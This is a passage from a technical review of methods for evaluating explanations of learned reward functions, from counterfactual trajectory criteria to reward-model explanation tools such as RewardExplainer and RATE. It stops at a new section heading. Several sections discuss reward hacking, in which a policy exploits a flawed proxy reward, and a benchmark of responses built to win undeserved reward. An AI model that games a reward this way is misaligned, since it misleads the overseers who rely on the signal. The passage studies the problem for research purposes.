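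A small enough error does guarantee a good choice if the test covers every behaviour. Let ε be the average absolute error on the test and m the share of the test taken up by the rarest behaviour. The errors on any two behaviours can't add up to more than ε/m. Choosing the behaviour with the highest predicted reward can lose at most the sum of the errors on that behaviour and on the real best one, so

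regret ≤ ε/m

In the second test, ε is 0.004 and m is 0.001, so the limit is 4. The actual loss is 3. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.3 would require an average error below 0.0003. Realistic environments have far more behaviours, many of which would never appear in a test, so this guarantee is rarely useful.

Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it using a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is a reward that stands in for the true one and must correlate positively with it on the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic example, the proxy is average speed and the true reward depends on commute times. The two agree under typical human driving, but a policy optimised for speed did worse than the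 human drivers. Laidlaw and colleagues also point out that a learned reward function should meet their definition of a correlated proxy if it predicts well on familiar data. A learned reward function can therefore pass a test on such data and still lead to reward hacking.

Earlier experiments had shown that weak correlation between proxy and true rewards was not the usual cause of reward hacking. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) measured this correlation over 30 trajectories at different points in training. Reward hacking occurred even where the correlation was clearly positive, and only one of the four environments had a negative correlation. The correlation was lower for fully trained policies than for early ones, though still high. An evaluator who tests only at the start of training would therefore overestimate the correlation for the fully trained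 policy.

Almost no imperfect proxy can have a guarantee that holds for every possible policy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the true return. They prove that, when policies may choose actions at random with any probabilities, an imperfect proxy is unhackable only if either the proxy or the true reward function is constant.

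More recent work aims for weaker guarantees. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a flawed reward function, and proves that the best policy for the repaired function does at least as well as a reference policy on the true reward. This rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, but it is a minimum standard that is easy to meet if the reference policy is poor. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of proxies that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward, so that the policy does not depend on one proxy's mistakes.

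An evaluator of explanations could use this idea by training several learners that score equally well and looking for behaviours on which they disagree. Wehner and colleagues already have ten networks for each generator. Strong disagreement would show that the pairs don't settle how the function rewards that behaviour. Agreement would be weaker evidence that they do, because all ten networks trained on the same pairs and could make the same mistake.

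A learner can also rank every behaviour correctly and still predict the result of training poorly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy can lead to arbitrarily slow improvement in the true reward. This happens when the responses a language model usually writes all receive nearly the same score, which gives training little signal. A less accurate model can produce faster improvement if it separates those responses more widely. To predict the result of a training run, an evaluator therefore needs to know both the order of the rewards for the starting policy's behaviour and how far apart they are.

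The most direct check is to test the learner on a policy's behaviour while the policy trains on the learned reward function. Another check, which takes less work, is to search for stretches of behaviour where the learned reward is much higher than the learner predicts. Training would push a policy toward the same stretches, but they barely affect the learner's average score.

### From result to next check

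| Observed pattern | What the evaluator can conclude | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Low score even on the generator's own pairs | The learner has not learned the function on familiar behaviour, and the cause is unknown | Add pairs, change the features, try another network |
| High score on own pairs, low score on others | The learner's rule does not carry over, but features and noise do not prevent accurate predictions on familiar pairs | Train one network on a mixture of sources |
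| High score on every source in the mixture | The features and network can handle all of those sources | Leave one source out of training |
| Good transfer, but no better than the true-reward formula | The learner may know the task without knowing the function's mistakes | Compute the partial correlation and test where the two rewards disagree |
| Good transfer, clearly better than the controls | The explanations carry information about the function that holds on the sources tested | Test other kinds of shift |
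| The ranking of methods changes with the learner | Each ranking applies only to its own learner | Check how the features suit each learner, then test the intended readers |
| A tuned method beats an untuned baseline | The tuned version did better on this measure, but part of its lead may come from tuning | Tune both equally and compare them on new games |
| High average score, large errors on the highest-reward behaviour | The learner can't reliably predict what a trained policy will do | Train a policy on the learned reward and test the learner on its behaviour |

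## Scoring single explanations by quality criteria

A program can apply quality criteria to each pair as soon as a generator makes it, without training a learner. This shortcut is useful only if a learner learns more from high-scoring pairs.

Wehner and colleagues collected nine criteria from research on counterfactual explanations and wrote formulas for six of them. The other three hold automatically in Emergency. For example, a counterfactual always obeys the rules of the environment because the player can take only legal actions.

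### The six criteria

Validity is the gap in average reward between the original and the counterfactual, whichever earned more:

validity = |R(t_org) − R(t_cf)|

The reasoning is that a difference in reward lets the reader work out which difference in behaviour caused it. But a pair with no gap can also be informative. The clearest way to show that the learned function sometimes placed no value on the extinguisher would be a pair of stretches that earn the same reward, with the player using the extinguisher in only one. That pair would have a validity of zero, so a generator that maximises validity would tend to pass over it.

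Proximity is the similarity between the two stretches. Without it, Wehner argues, the counterfactual is just another unrelated example. The measure is the modified Hausdorff distance, which pairs each step of one stretch with the most similar step of the other and averages the differences. It then repeats this in the opposite direction and keeps the larger average:

d(A, B) = (1/N_A) Σ_a min_b dist(a, b)

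distance = max(d(A, B), d(B, A))

Here a and b are steps in stretches A and B, and N_A is the number of steps in A. The difference between two steps, dist(a, b), is the sum of three parts:

- 1.5 times the number of squares between the two player positions, counted horizontally and vertically
- 0.5 if the player took different actions
- the number of edits that would turn one list of people's positions into the other

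Suppose the player walks right for three steps in the original and down for three steps in the counterfactual, and nobody is rescued. The actions always differ, and the closest match for every step is the first step of the other stretch, which is 0, 1 or 2 squares away. The differences are 0.5, 2 and 3.5, so the distance is 2. Wehner and colleagues tried several multipliers and chose those whose results matched their own sense of similarity. The measure ignores the order of the steps and any obstacles, so two squares on either side of an obstacle count as close even if the walk between them is long.

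Diversity measures how much a pair differs from those the reader has already seen, so it depends on the order in which the generator makes them, and the first pair always scores zero. One part of the score is the average difference in length from the three previous counterfactuals closest in length. If those had 2, 3 and 4 steps, a new one with 5 steps would score 2. Wehner treats starting times the same way and also compares starting states. The last part depends on whether the counterfactual earned more or less reward than the original. If three quarters of the earlier counterfactuals earned more than their originals, a new one that earns less gets 0.75, and one that earns more gets 0.25.

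State importance should be high when a pair starts at a critical moment, where the policy strongly prefers some actions to others. Wehner and colleagues give the formula

−Σ_a π(a|s₀) log π(a|s₀)

where π(a|s₀) is the probability of action a in the starting state. They call this negative entropy and maximise it, but it is the entropy itself, which is highest when the policy has no preference. With four actions, the formula gives 1.39 if each has a probability of 25%, and 0.17 if one has 97% and the others 1% each. Maximising it would select the undecided state, the opposite of what they intended. The error may exist only in print. Their code is public and should show which sign the experiments used, but until someone checks it, the results for this criterion are hard to interpret.

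Even with the right sign, the formula measures how certain the policy is of its action, not how much the choice matters. A policy can be almost certain to turn left even when turning right would reduce the expected return very little. Other researchers have measured how much a choice matters by the gap in expected return between the best action and the worst or average one, but the method Wehner and colleagues used to train their policy does not estimate this gap.

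Realisticness is the gap in reward again, this time with its sign:

realisticness = R(t_cf) − R(t_org)

The formula measures how much a counterfactual improves on the policy's behaviour. The argument for using it to measure realism is that a counterfactual is realistic if a policy trained on the reward function would be likely to produce it, and that such a policy tends to produce behaviour with a high reward. But a policy trained on the function also produced the original, so a counterfactual that earns far more suggests behaviour that is unusual for that policy. The probability that the policy takes the counterfactual's actions would measure realism directly.

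Sparsity, in most research on counterfactuals, means changing few features of the input, so that a person has fewer differences to think about. Wehner and colleagues instead minimise the combined length of the two stretches:

len(t_org) + len(t_cf)

A ten-step pair that differs in only one step would be sparse in the usual sense but scores poorly on this criterion, while a two-step pair scores well even if all of the player's actions differ.

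### Combining the criteria

The six measures have different units, so Wehner and colleagues rescale each one to run from 0 to 1:

(value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Low values are better for distance and length, so their scales are reversed. To find the minimum and maximum, the method generates 20 pairs with random weights, widens the range if any pair falls outside it, and repeats until the range stops changing. The printed rule keeps the larger of the old and new minimum, which is presumably a misprint because it would stop the range from widening downwards. The quality value is the sum of the rescaled criteria, each multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1.

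They chose the weights in a "calibration phase" by keeping the most informative of the 30 random sets. The table applies their best published weights to two invented candidates.

| Criterion | Weight | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.982 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Proximity | 0.980 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Diversity | 0.576 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| State importance | 0.528 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Realisticness | 0.303 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
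| Sparsity | 0.851 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| **Quality value** | | **2.59** | **2.70** |
| Quality value without sparsity | | 2.00 | 1.89 |

Candidate A shows a much larger difference in reward, but B scores higher because its stretches are shorter and more alike. A would score higher without the sparsity criterion, which had little connection with what a network learned in the experiments below.

In a weighted sum, high scores on some criteria can also offset a failure on another. Suppose a third candidate pair consists of two very short, almost identical stretches with the same reward. It scores 0 on validity and 0.5 on realisticness, but 1 on both proximity and sparsity. If it scores 0.2 on diversity and 0.6 on state importance, its quality value is 2.41, not far below A's. Requiring a minimum gap in reward would exclude such pairs, but it would also exclude the zero-gap pair that reveals the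 problem with the extinguisher.

Validity and realisticness overlap because both depend on the gap in reward between the counterfactual and the original. A larger gap always raises validity, but it raises realisticness when the counterfactual earns more and lowers it when the counterfactual earns less. If the largest gaps in the two directions are the same size, as the table assumes, the published weights make a gap count 36% more when the counterfactual earns more than when it earns less. With equal weights on the two criteria, it would count three times as much. The reader would then mostly see examples of how the policy could have earned more, and fewer of what the reward function penalises. Diversity partly counteracts this by favouring whichever direction has been rarer.

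### Trade-offs and actual influence

To see how the criteria conflict, Wehner and colleagues ran DaC with 1,000 random sets of weights and recorded every candidate, including those it rejected. Candidates with high validity tended to score low on proximity, sparsity and diversity. They suggest that large gaps in reward usually require behaviour that is longer and differs more from the original. Validity and state importance tended to rise together, perhaps because both are higher in the phases of a game when more reward is at stake. Diversity, which favours varied starting points and lengths, conflicted with state importance and sparsity, which favour particular ones.

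They also measured how much each criterion influenced the choice. The weights were random, so each criterion had the same weight on average, but some criteria influenced the choice much more than others.

| Criterion | Share of candidates that the chosen pair beat on this criterion | Correlation between the criterion and the quality value |
|---|---|---|
| State importance | 82.7% | 0.32 |
| Validity | 79.6% | 0.34 |
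| Realisticness | 69.7% | 0.12 |
| Proximity | 55.7% | 0.25 |
| Sparsity | 52.9% | 0.18 |
| Diversity | 36.6% | −0.10 |

The rescaling explains much of this. A few very long pairs stretch the range for sparsity, so nearly all ordinary pairs score close to 1. For diversity, the first few pairs score very high and later ones end up close to 0. In both cases the candidates' scores differ so little that even a large weight has a small effect. A weight of 0.9 on sparsity therefore affects the choice less than the same weight on validity. Dividing each criterion by its standard deviation among the candidates would make the weights easier to compare.

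### Quality values of the three generators

Wehner and colleagues compared the generators on 1,000 pairs each, again with random weights. A pair with a perfect score on every criterion would average a quality value of 3.

| | MCTO | DaC | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality value | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

The differences in quality value are statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁷), but MCTO scores only 0.12 higher than DaC and takes almost three times as long. Most of MCTO's lead comes from realisticness, and DaC does slightly better on validity and state importance.

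Random may score low mainly because it makes only one pair per game, rather than because its actions are random. MCTO and DaC choose the best of about 70 candidates from each game, one for each starting point. Wehner tested a version of DaC that deviated from the original once and then acted at random. Its average quality value was 1.351, compared with 1.347 when it followed the policy after the deviation. Choosing among many starting points seems to matter more than choosing good actions. An evaluator could check this by making 70 Random pairs per game and keeping the best, which would take about three seconds, less than DaC needs.

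The three generators rank in the same order by quality value as by informativeness to the neural network. Wehner and colleagues take this as a sign that optimising the quality value is useful. The match is weak evidence, since two unrelated rankings of three items agree one time in six. The rankings also differ for the linear learner, where DaC came first in informativeness.

### Whether the criteria predict informativeness

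The calibration phase provides a more detailed test. MCTO generated pairs with 30 sets of weights, and the networks trained on these pairs all predicted rewards for the same 6,000 unseen pairs, 200 from each set. Wehner and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between each criterion's weight and the informativeness of the resulting pairs.

Validity had the strongest correlation on both tasks. Realisticness, proximity, diversity and state importance had moderate correlations. Sparsity had a correlation close to zero on the single task and a negative one on the contrastive task. When Wehner repeated the analysis with DaC and with linear models, the order of the criteria changed.

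| Generator and learner | Strongest correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MCTO, network | Validity on both tasks | Sparsity on the contrastive task |
| DaC, network | Validity, with realisticness also strong on the single task | State importance on the contrastive task |
| MCTO, linear | Realisticness on both tasks | None |
| DaC, linear | Validity on the contrastive task, realisticness on the single task | State importance on the contrastive task |

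Validity is important in every row, and the best and worst sets of weights also suggest this. For the network, validity had a weight of at least 0.878 in the best set for each generator and task, and at most 0.412 in the worst. State importance is more puzzling, because its weight had a moderate positive correlation with informativeness for MCTO but was above 0.92 in three of the four worst sets.

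Thirty sets of weights are too few to establish much beyond this. With 30 points, a correlation must exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. An observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.66, so the order of the four moderate criteria could easily be due to chance. If none of the six criteria mattered, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least one appeared significant on a given task. Wehner and colleagues' error bars don't show this uncertainty, because they reflect only differences among networks trained on the same pairs.

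The validity result could also come partly from the test itself. Pairs with large reward gaps affect the correlation most, which gives an advantage to networks trained on similar pairs. Repeating the test on pairs that no generator had selected for their reward would remove this advantage.

Another possible explanation for sparsity's weak result is that changing its weight barely changed the length of the pairs. The correlations use the weight on each criterion, and the weight on sparsity has little effect on which pair the generator chooses. An evaluator could instead correlate informativeness with the average length of the pairs in each set, which would require no new training. The published best weights include a high one for sparsity, but Wehner and colleagues say this may be a fluke.

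A more direct experiment would drop one criterion at a time. The evaluator would generate pairs with all six criteria and then with each one removed, using several new batches of games for each version. Seven versions with five batches each would take 35 sets of pairs, about as many as the original experiment, and every set would help the evaluator decide whether to keep a particular criterion.

None of these experiments tests whether a high score makes an individual pair more informative, because informativeness is a property of the whole set of training pairs. For a closer test, an evaluator could make 1,600 pairs with one generator, train one network on the half with the highest quality values and another on the rest, and test both on the same unrelated pairs.

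### Why people may need shorter explanations

The network's input is the same size however long the stretches are, so a long pair takes no more computation than a short one, but a person has to watch and remember every step. Wehner points out that people can keep only a few features in mind at once, while a network can adjust to many, and warns against dropping sparsity before testing it with people. A longer stretch also makes it harder to tell which step earned the reward, because the reader sees only the average.

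Pairs can also be too short. MCTO's pairs average 2.8 steps, which is enough to show a rescue but not a plan such as crossing the building to reach the extinguisher. The best length for a person is probably between the shortest possible and whatever length suits the network, but the existing experiments offer no way to estimate it.

Wehner and colleagues propose repeating the calibration for each user, since people may need different weights from a network and from one another. This would be difficult in practice because even with only 20 pairs per set, thirty sets would mean showing each person 600 pairs and testing them after every set. People would also remember what they had learned from earlier sets, so later sets would appear more informative. Using a different group of people for each set would avoid this carryover, but the weights would no longer be personal.

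### Criteria for explaining policies

Researchers who explain policies have developed criteria that address some of these weaknesses. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) explains why an agent did not take a particular action by finding a nearby state in which it would. It searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to that alternative and scores the sequence on three criteria. Lower scores are better on all three.

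Reachability is the number of actions in the sequence. Gajcin and Dusparic use it because proximity doesn't account for obstacles, which can put two similar-looking states many steps apart. CTEs avoid part of this problem, since both stretches start in the same state and the player can carry out the counterfactual. For a CTE, reachability would be the length of the counterfactual, which sparsity already covers.

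Fidelity is based on how likely the agent is to take the actions in the sequence:

F = 1 − p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n

where each p is the probability of one action, calculated from the agent's own estimates of what each action is worth. In their example, an agent can open a door with a red or a blue key and prefers the blue one. An explanation in which it collects the red key would misrepresent how it behaves. This is much closer to the ordinary meaning of realistic than a gap in reward is, and a generator of CTEs could calculate it from the policy it already uses. The product does shrink as the sequence gets longer. If every action has a probability of 0.8, F is 0.36 for two actions and 0.74 for six, so fidelity partly repeats reachability. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities would remove the effect of length.

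High fidelity isn't always desirable in an explanation of a reward function. The function may make its worst mistakes on behaviour that the current policy would almost never produce but a later policy could.

Stochastic certainty deals with environments in which the same actions can have different results. It is defined as

S = 1 − P(the agent chooses the desired action after the sequence)

Gajcin and Dusparic estimate the probability by running the sequence repeatedly. If the agent chooses the desired action in 18 of 20 runs, S is 0.1. Emergency doesn't need this criterion, because the same actions from the same state always lead to the same result. In a less predictable environment, one stretch of a CTE might receive more reward than the other through luck. The generator could repeat both sets of actions many times and keep the pair only if the same stretch usually received more.

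RACCER first discards every sequence that doesn't lead to the desired action, then chooses the remaining sequence with the lowest weighted sum of the three criteria. A sequence that fails this validity requirement can't compensate by being short.

In a user study, Gajcin and Dusparic found that RACCER's explanations helped people understand and predict an agent's behaviour better than those of an earlier method. The two methods differ in both their search and their criteria, so the result supports RACCER as a whole but doesn't show which criterion helped.

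Few criteria have even this much support from tests with people. Wehner notes that research on counterfactual explanations has drawn criticism for neglecting user studies, citing *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, a 2021 survey by Mark Keane, Eoin Kenny, Eoin Delaney and Barry Smyth. Wehner and colleagues also cite this survey among their sources for proximity, realisticness and sparsity. A criterion may therefore appear in many papers only because researchers find it plausible. The formulas need testing as well. Even if people learn more from realistic or sparse counterfactuals, a gap in reward may not measure realism, and a step count may not measure sparsity.

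## Testing explanations of language-model reward models

The learner in Emergency needed 46 hand-chosen features, but a language model can read responses directly. It can also read a written explanation, such as "favours answers with numbered steps", and apply it to new responses. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to choose features and can't invalidate the test by omitting an important one. However, a language model, unlike the network in Emergency, can guess many choices from prior knowledge alone.

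Text is also easy to change, so an evaluator can test the same explanation by having a language model add numbered steps to a response and checking whether the reward model gives the new version a higher score.

### Rewriting along a fixed list of attributes

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, start from two responses to the same prompt and a list of 15 attributes, such as clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, a language model picks out the relevant words in a response and rewrites the text around them, making the preferred response worse on that attribute and the rejected response better. The reward model then compares each rewrite with the other original response. The rewrite is a counterfactual if the reward model's preference flips and a semifactual if it stays the same.

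The share of pairs in which changing an attribute flips the preference measures how sensitive the reward model is to that attribute. Jiang and colleagues could partly check this measure because they knew how three reward models had been trained. Only one was trained on a dataset about harmful requests. On that dataset, when the preferred response got worse, this model was most sensitive to harmlessness, sensitivity, neutrality and whether the response avoided answering. Its ranking of the 15 attributes correlated at only 0.16 and 0.10 with the other two models' rankings, which correlated at 0.68 with each other. The method can therefore detect a known difference in training, though this doesn't confirm the measured sensitivity to any single attribute.

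The rewrites also exposed a fault in the reward model, which, in an example about betting on dog fights, gave the refusal a higher reward when it was made disrespectful to the user. Jiang and colleagues found a similar preference for disrespectful rewrites in two larger reward models.

A flip rate depends on the pairs as well as the reward model. A rewrite that lowers the preferred response's reward by 1 flips the preference if the two rewards were 0.5 apart, but not if they were 3 apart. The attributes are also broad, so a flip after a loss of "clarity" doesn't show which change in the wording mattered.

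### Adding and removing a claimed behaviour

RewardExplainer, which He and colleagues described in a preprint from September 2026, writes its own statements instead of choosing from a list. The test of a statement has five steps:

1. The explainer, a language model, receives a prompt and two responses, and states a behaviour that may explain why one scored higher.
2. A second language model checks that the behaviour is present in the higher-scoring response and absent or weaker in the other. It also picks out short phrases that show this.
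3. A rewriting model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and changes as little else as possible.
4. The rewriting model removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring response in the same way.
5. The reward model scores both rewrites. The statement succeeds in both directions if the addition raised the reward and the removal lowered it.

In one example, the prompt is "Why can cattle fly?" and the statement being tested is that the better response answers directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker response raised its reward from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the answer to the end of the stronger response lowered its reward from 7.06 to 5.75, so the statement passed.

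He and colleagues trained the explainer in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate statements that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written for 4,825 pairs. In the second, it wrote several candidate statements for each of 4,000 pairs, and the researchers ran the intervention test on them. Preference training then made the explainer more likely to write statements like those that passed in both directions and less likely to write ones like the rest.

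For the final test, He and colleagues used 300 response pairs that were not in the training data, with three statements for each pair. The table gives the results for FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3, with the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B as the explainer. The last column shows how often a language model, given a statement and both responses, could tell which response the reward model had preferred.

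| Source of statements | Addition raised reward | Removal lowered reward | Both | Preference prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Explanations | 27.44% | 28.33% | 21.05% | 74.47% |
| GPT-4o | 45.64% | 43.51% | 35.57% | 74.56% |
| Qwen3-4B before preference training | 45.00% | 42.46% | 32.33% | 73.56% |
| Qwen3-4B after preference training | 65.33% | 58.55% | 48.44% | 91.56% |

Preference training also helped with two other reward models. With the same explainer, success in both directions rose from 27.14% to 41.43% on a Skywork model, but only from 37.96% to 42.86% on RM-Mistral-7B. Three training runs for RM-Mistral-7B gave between 42.86% and 44.49%, so the improvement probably isn't due to chance differences between runs.

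### What the success rates measure

A rewrite counts as a success however little the reward changes, and almost any edit changes the reward slightly. If an irrelevant edit were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, an irrelevant statement would pass in both directions 25% of the time. The 48.44% therefore probably includes some statements that passed by chance. An evaluator could measure how often this happens by running the same test with statements taken from unrelated pairs. He and colleagues made random edits, but used them only to compare the quality of the rewriting.

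The success rates in a single direction are harder to explain, because three of the four sources are below the 50% that random edits would give. Many statements may have failed the check in step 2 and been counted as failures without any rewriting. The rates seem to include all three statements for all 300 pairs, which is consistent with this, since 48.44% is 436 out of 900 and 32.33% is 291 out of 900.

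If so, a rough calculation can separate the two kinds of failure. Let q be the share of statements that pass the check, and suppose that success in one direction is independent of success in the other for those statements. Then

q = (addition rate × removal rate) / rate for both

This gives 59% before preference training and 79% after it. Among the statements that passed the check, additions would have worked 76% of the time before training and 83% after it, while removals would have worked 72% of the time before and 74% after. On this reading, preference training mostly taught the explainer to describe a real difference between the two responses, and did much less to help it find behaviours that affect the reward.

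The calculation could be wrong because some statements may describe a behaviour that the reward model penalises. These would tend to fail in both directions even though they passed the check. He and colleagues could resolve this by publishing the number of statements that failed at step 2.

The comparison with Contrastive Explanations also needs care, because He and colleagues changed the method. Jiang and colleagues try all 15 attributes on the reward model to find out which ones matter. In He and colleagues' version, GPT-4o looks at the two responses and picks three attributes from the list. The 21.05% therefore measures how well GPT-4o guesses among broad attributes without testing them on the reward model.

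The trained explainer also has an advantage over GPT-4o because it learned from the outcomes of the same kind of test. This is legitimate, since the test pairs were new and passing the test is the aim. But the explainer may also have learned which statements lead a rewriting model to make helpful changes. For example, "Provides additional context" lets the rewriting model improve a response in several ways at once. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the training rewrites and GPT-5-mini wrote the test rewrites, but both come from OpenAI and may edit responses in similar ways. Having people make the edits for a sample of statements would be a more independent test.

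### Predicting the pair that produced the statement

The rise in preference prediction from 73.56% to 91.56% measures something much weaker than the informativeness test from Emergency does, although the two look similar. The explainer's prompt labels the winning response the "target" and asks why the reward model prefers it. A language-model judge then receives the explainer's statement and the same two responses in random order, and must choose the response that the statement favours.

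A statement can therefore reveal the winner just by describing it. Suppose the winning response mentions Paris and the other doesn't. The statement "Mentions a European capital" would let the judge pick the winner every time, even if the reward model gave no weight to capitals. He et al. ask for statements that would generalise, but the score doesn't measure whether they do. Highlighted words that reveal a classifier's label cause the same problem.

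A simple control would be to swap the labels and tell the explainer that the losing response won. If the judge then picked the false winner about 90% of the time, a high score would show only that the explainer can describe whichever response it is told won.

The 300 pairs test whether the explainer can write statements for new pairs, which is useful to someone who plans to run it on every pair. They don't test whether a person who has read the statements could predict the reward model's choice on a pair the explainer hasn't seen.

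He and colleagues also condensed the statements from 100 pairs into 15 general ones about RM-Mistral-7B, but they don't report using these to predict new choices. Some of the 15 seem to conflict. According to one, the reward model favours answers with little "unnecessary commentary", but according to another, it favours answers with extra background and broader implications. Both could be true for different prompts, but a reader would not know which to apply.

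### Side effects of rewriting

In the cattle example, the weaker response contained the muddled claim that cattle "have wings or the ability to fly" but can't fly naturally. The rewrite added a direct answer at the start, as intended, but also added a clear, correct statement that the response had lacked. The reward may have risen because of the correctness, the position of the answer, or both.

He and colleagues asked two language models to rate rewrites for 50 pairs, and the average ratings were above 9 out of 10. One of these models had also written the rewrites. A high rating also doesn't rule out small changes that affect the reward.

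Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, use film reviews to demonstrate the problem. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, although they had instructed it to change nothing else. In one example, the FsfairX reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

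Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time and restore the original attribute. The second rewrite of that review began with a vowel again but had no typos, and it also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, as it should. For a response y that lacks the attribute, the method calculates

R(add(y)) − R(remove(add(y)))

and for a response that has it,

R(add(remove(y))) − R(remove(y))

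It then averages these differences over a dataset. As the researchers increased the share of misspelled words, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average under two assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes don't depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the attribute. The second is that these changes affect the reward by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present.

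He and colleagues compare each rewrite only with its original. They require a statement to hold both when the behaviour is added and when it is removed, which gives some protection against side effects of rewriting. Suppose the rewriting model also tidies every response, which adds 1 to the reward. Adding an irrelevant behaviour would appear to raise the reward by 1, but so would removing it, so the statement that the behaviour raises the reward would correctly fail. The same statement about a behaviour that is really worth 0.3 would fail too, because removing the behaviour would change the reward by 1 − 0.3 = +0.7 instead of lowering it. Rewriting twice would recover the 0.3, since both versions would be equally tidy.

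Neither approach accounts for side effects that appear when the behaviour is added and disappear when it is removed. Adding sympathy to a response usually makes it longer, and removing sympathy makes it shorter. If a reward model gives longer responses higher rewards regardless of sympathy, a statement about sympathy would still pass in both directions, and RATE would also report a positive effect. This breaks the first assumption. An evaluator could check for an effect of length by adding neutral sentences of the same length and comparing the change in reward.

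On several leading reward models, RATE estimated much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of longer and shorter responses did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from other differences between long and short responses in the data. Nobody knows the true effects for these models, so the main support for RATE's estimates comes from experiments such as the one with typos.

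Rewriting twice would be inexpensive. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. At that rate, testing all 900 of RewardExplainer's statements would take 1,800 more rewrites and cost a few dollars. Because RATE averages over a dataset, an evaluator could also use it to test a general statement on hundreds of new prompts. The size of each effect would help a reader decide what to expect when two statements conflict.

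### A learner that receives only the principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run a test much closer to the one in Emergency. They explain a set of human preferences with a short list of principles, such as "select the response that is concise and to the point". A language model suggests principles for each training pair, and the method merges similar ones. It then checks how often each principle picks the response that people preferred, and keeps the best few. To test the list, they give a language model only these principles and have it choose between responses in pairs that weren't used to create them.

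The researchers used 65 pairs to find the principles and another 65 to test them. GPT-4o agreed with the human preferences on 72.56% of the test pairs without the principles and 68.46% with them. The principles didn't help because GPT-4o could already roughly predict what people liked.

They therefore reversed every preference in the data and repeated the experiment. GPT-4o agreed with only 26.92% of the reversed test preferences without principles and 66.41% with them. Since its prior knowledge favored the wrong answers, the improvement must have come from the principles. In a larger test, with 324 pairs for training and 324 for testing, the principles raised agreement from 33.80% to 61.47%.

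The score depends on which model is given the principles. With lists written by GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo improved only from 35.90% to 39.49%. The researchers then gave the list that had done best on the training pairs to two models from another company, Anthropic.

| Model that applied the list | Agreement without it | Agreement with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.15% | 70.00% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24.23% | 58.85% |
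| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.92% | 59.65% |

These results on the reversed preferences show that the list can help models other than the one that wrote it. But the reversed data is an unusually easy case. Reversing all of GPT-4o's ordinary choices would give 72.31% agreement on the smaller test, so the single instruction "choose the worse response" might do as well as the whole list. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few unusual principles may be enough to make a model adopt an "opposite persona". A high score therefore doesn't show that each principle was informative.

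A more demanding test would use preferences that differ from the usual ones in only some respects. Findeis and colleagues tried this with two groups of people. A list made from one group's choices reproduced 77% of those choices, compared with 58% without a list and 50% with the other group's list. The comparison with the other group's list is a good control, but the test used the same pairs that the group's own list was made from.

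The method explains human preferences, but a reward model trained on those preferences may have learned something else. *UNMASK* (2026) has the same limitation. It looked for shortcuts in RewardBench2, a preference benchmark, and found that length and formatting strongly predicted the preferred response in some parts of the data, but it did not check whether any reward model used them there.

The test would need few changes to work on a reward model. The evaluator would replace the human choices with the reward model's choices, extract the principles, and have a different language model use them to predict the reward model's choices on new prompts. The controls for prior knowledge would be the same as in Emergency: predictions made without principles, predictions made with principles extracted from another reward model, and a separate score for pairs on which the reward model and people disagree.

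A principle could pass this test without describing what drives the reward. If accurate responses also tend to be long, "select the longer response" will predict many choices even if the reward model ignores length. Findeis and colleagues warn that their principles are only correlated with the choices, and that different lists may fit equally well. An evaluator can test each successful principle by rerunning the reward model on rewritten responses, which Findeis and colleagues can't do with their human annotators. This would show whether the behaviour the principle describes affects the score.

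### Using explanations to repair a reward model

He and colleagues also tested whether their statements help to fix a reward model. They looked for pairs on which the reward model disagreed with people and kept the statements that passed the intervention test. They used these statements to list suspected biases, such as padding an answer or using impressive language. They then added each bias to responses that people had rejected, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better response.

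FsfairX originally scored 70.22% on RewardHackBench, a benchmark of responses designed to earn undeserved rewards. It scored 77.84% after this training and 74.77% after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. More than half of the improvement therefore came from training on more data. The targeted data added about 3 points more than ordinary data for FsfairX, 2.5 for RM-Mistral-7B and 0.4 for the Skywork model.

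This is evidence that the statements are useful beyond the pairs that produced them. It doesn't show that they identified faults specific to each reward model, because padding and impressive language are well-known problems. Training on data built from a standard list of biases, without RewardExplainer, would help test whether they did.

### Features inside the reward model

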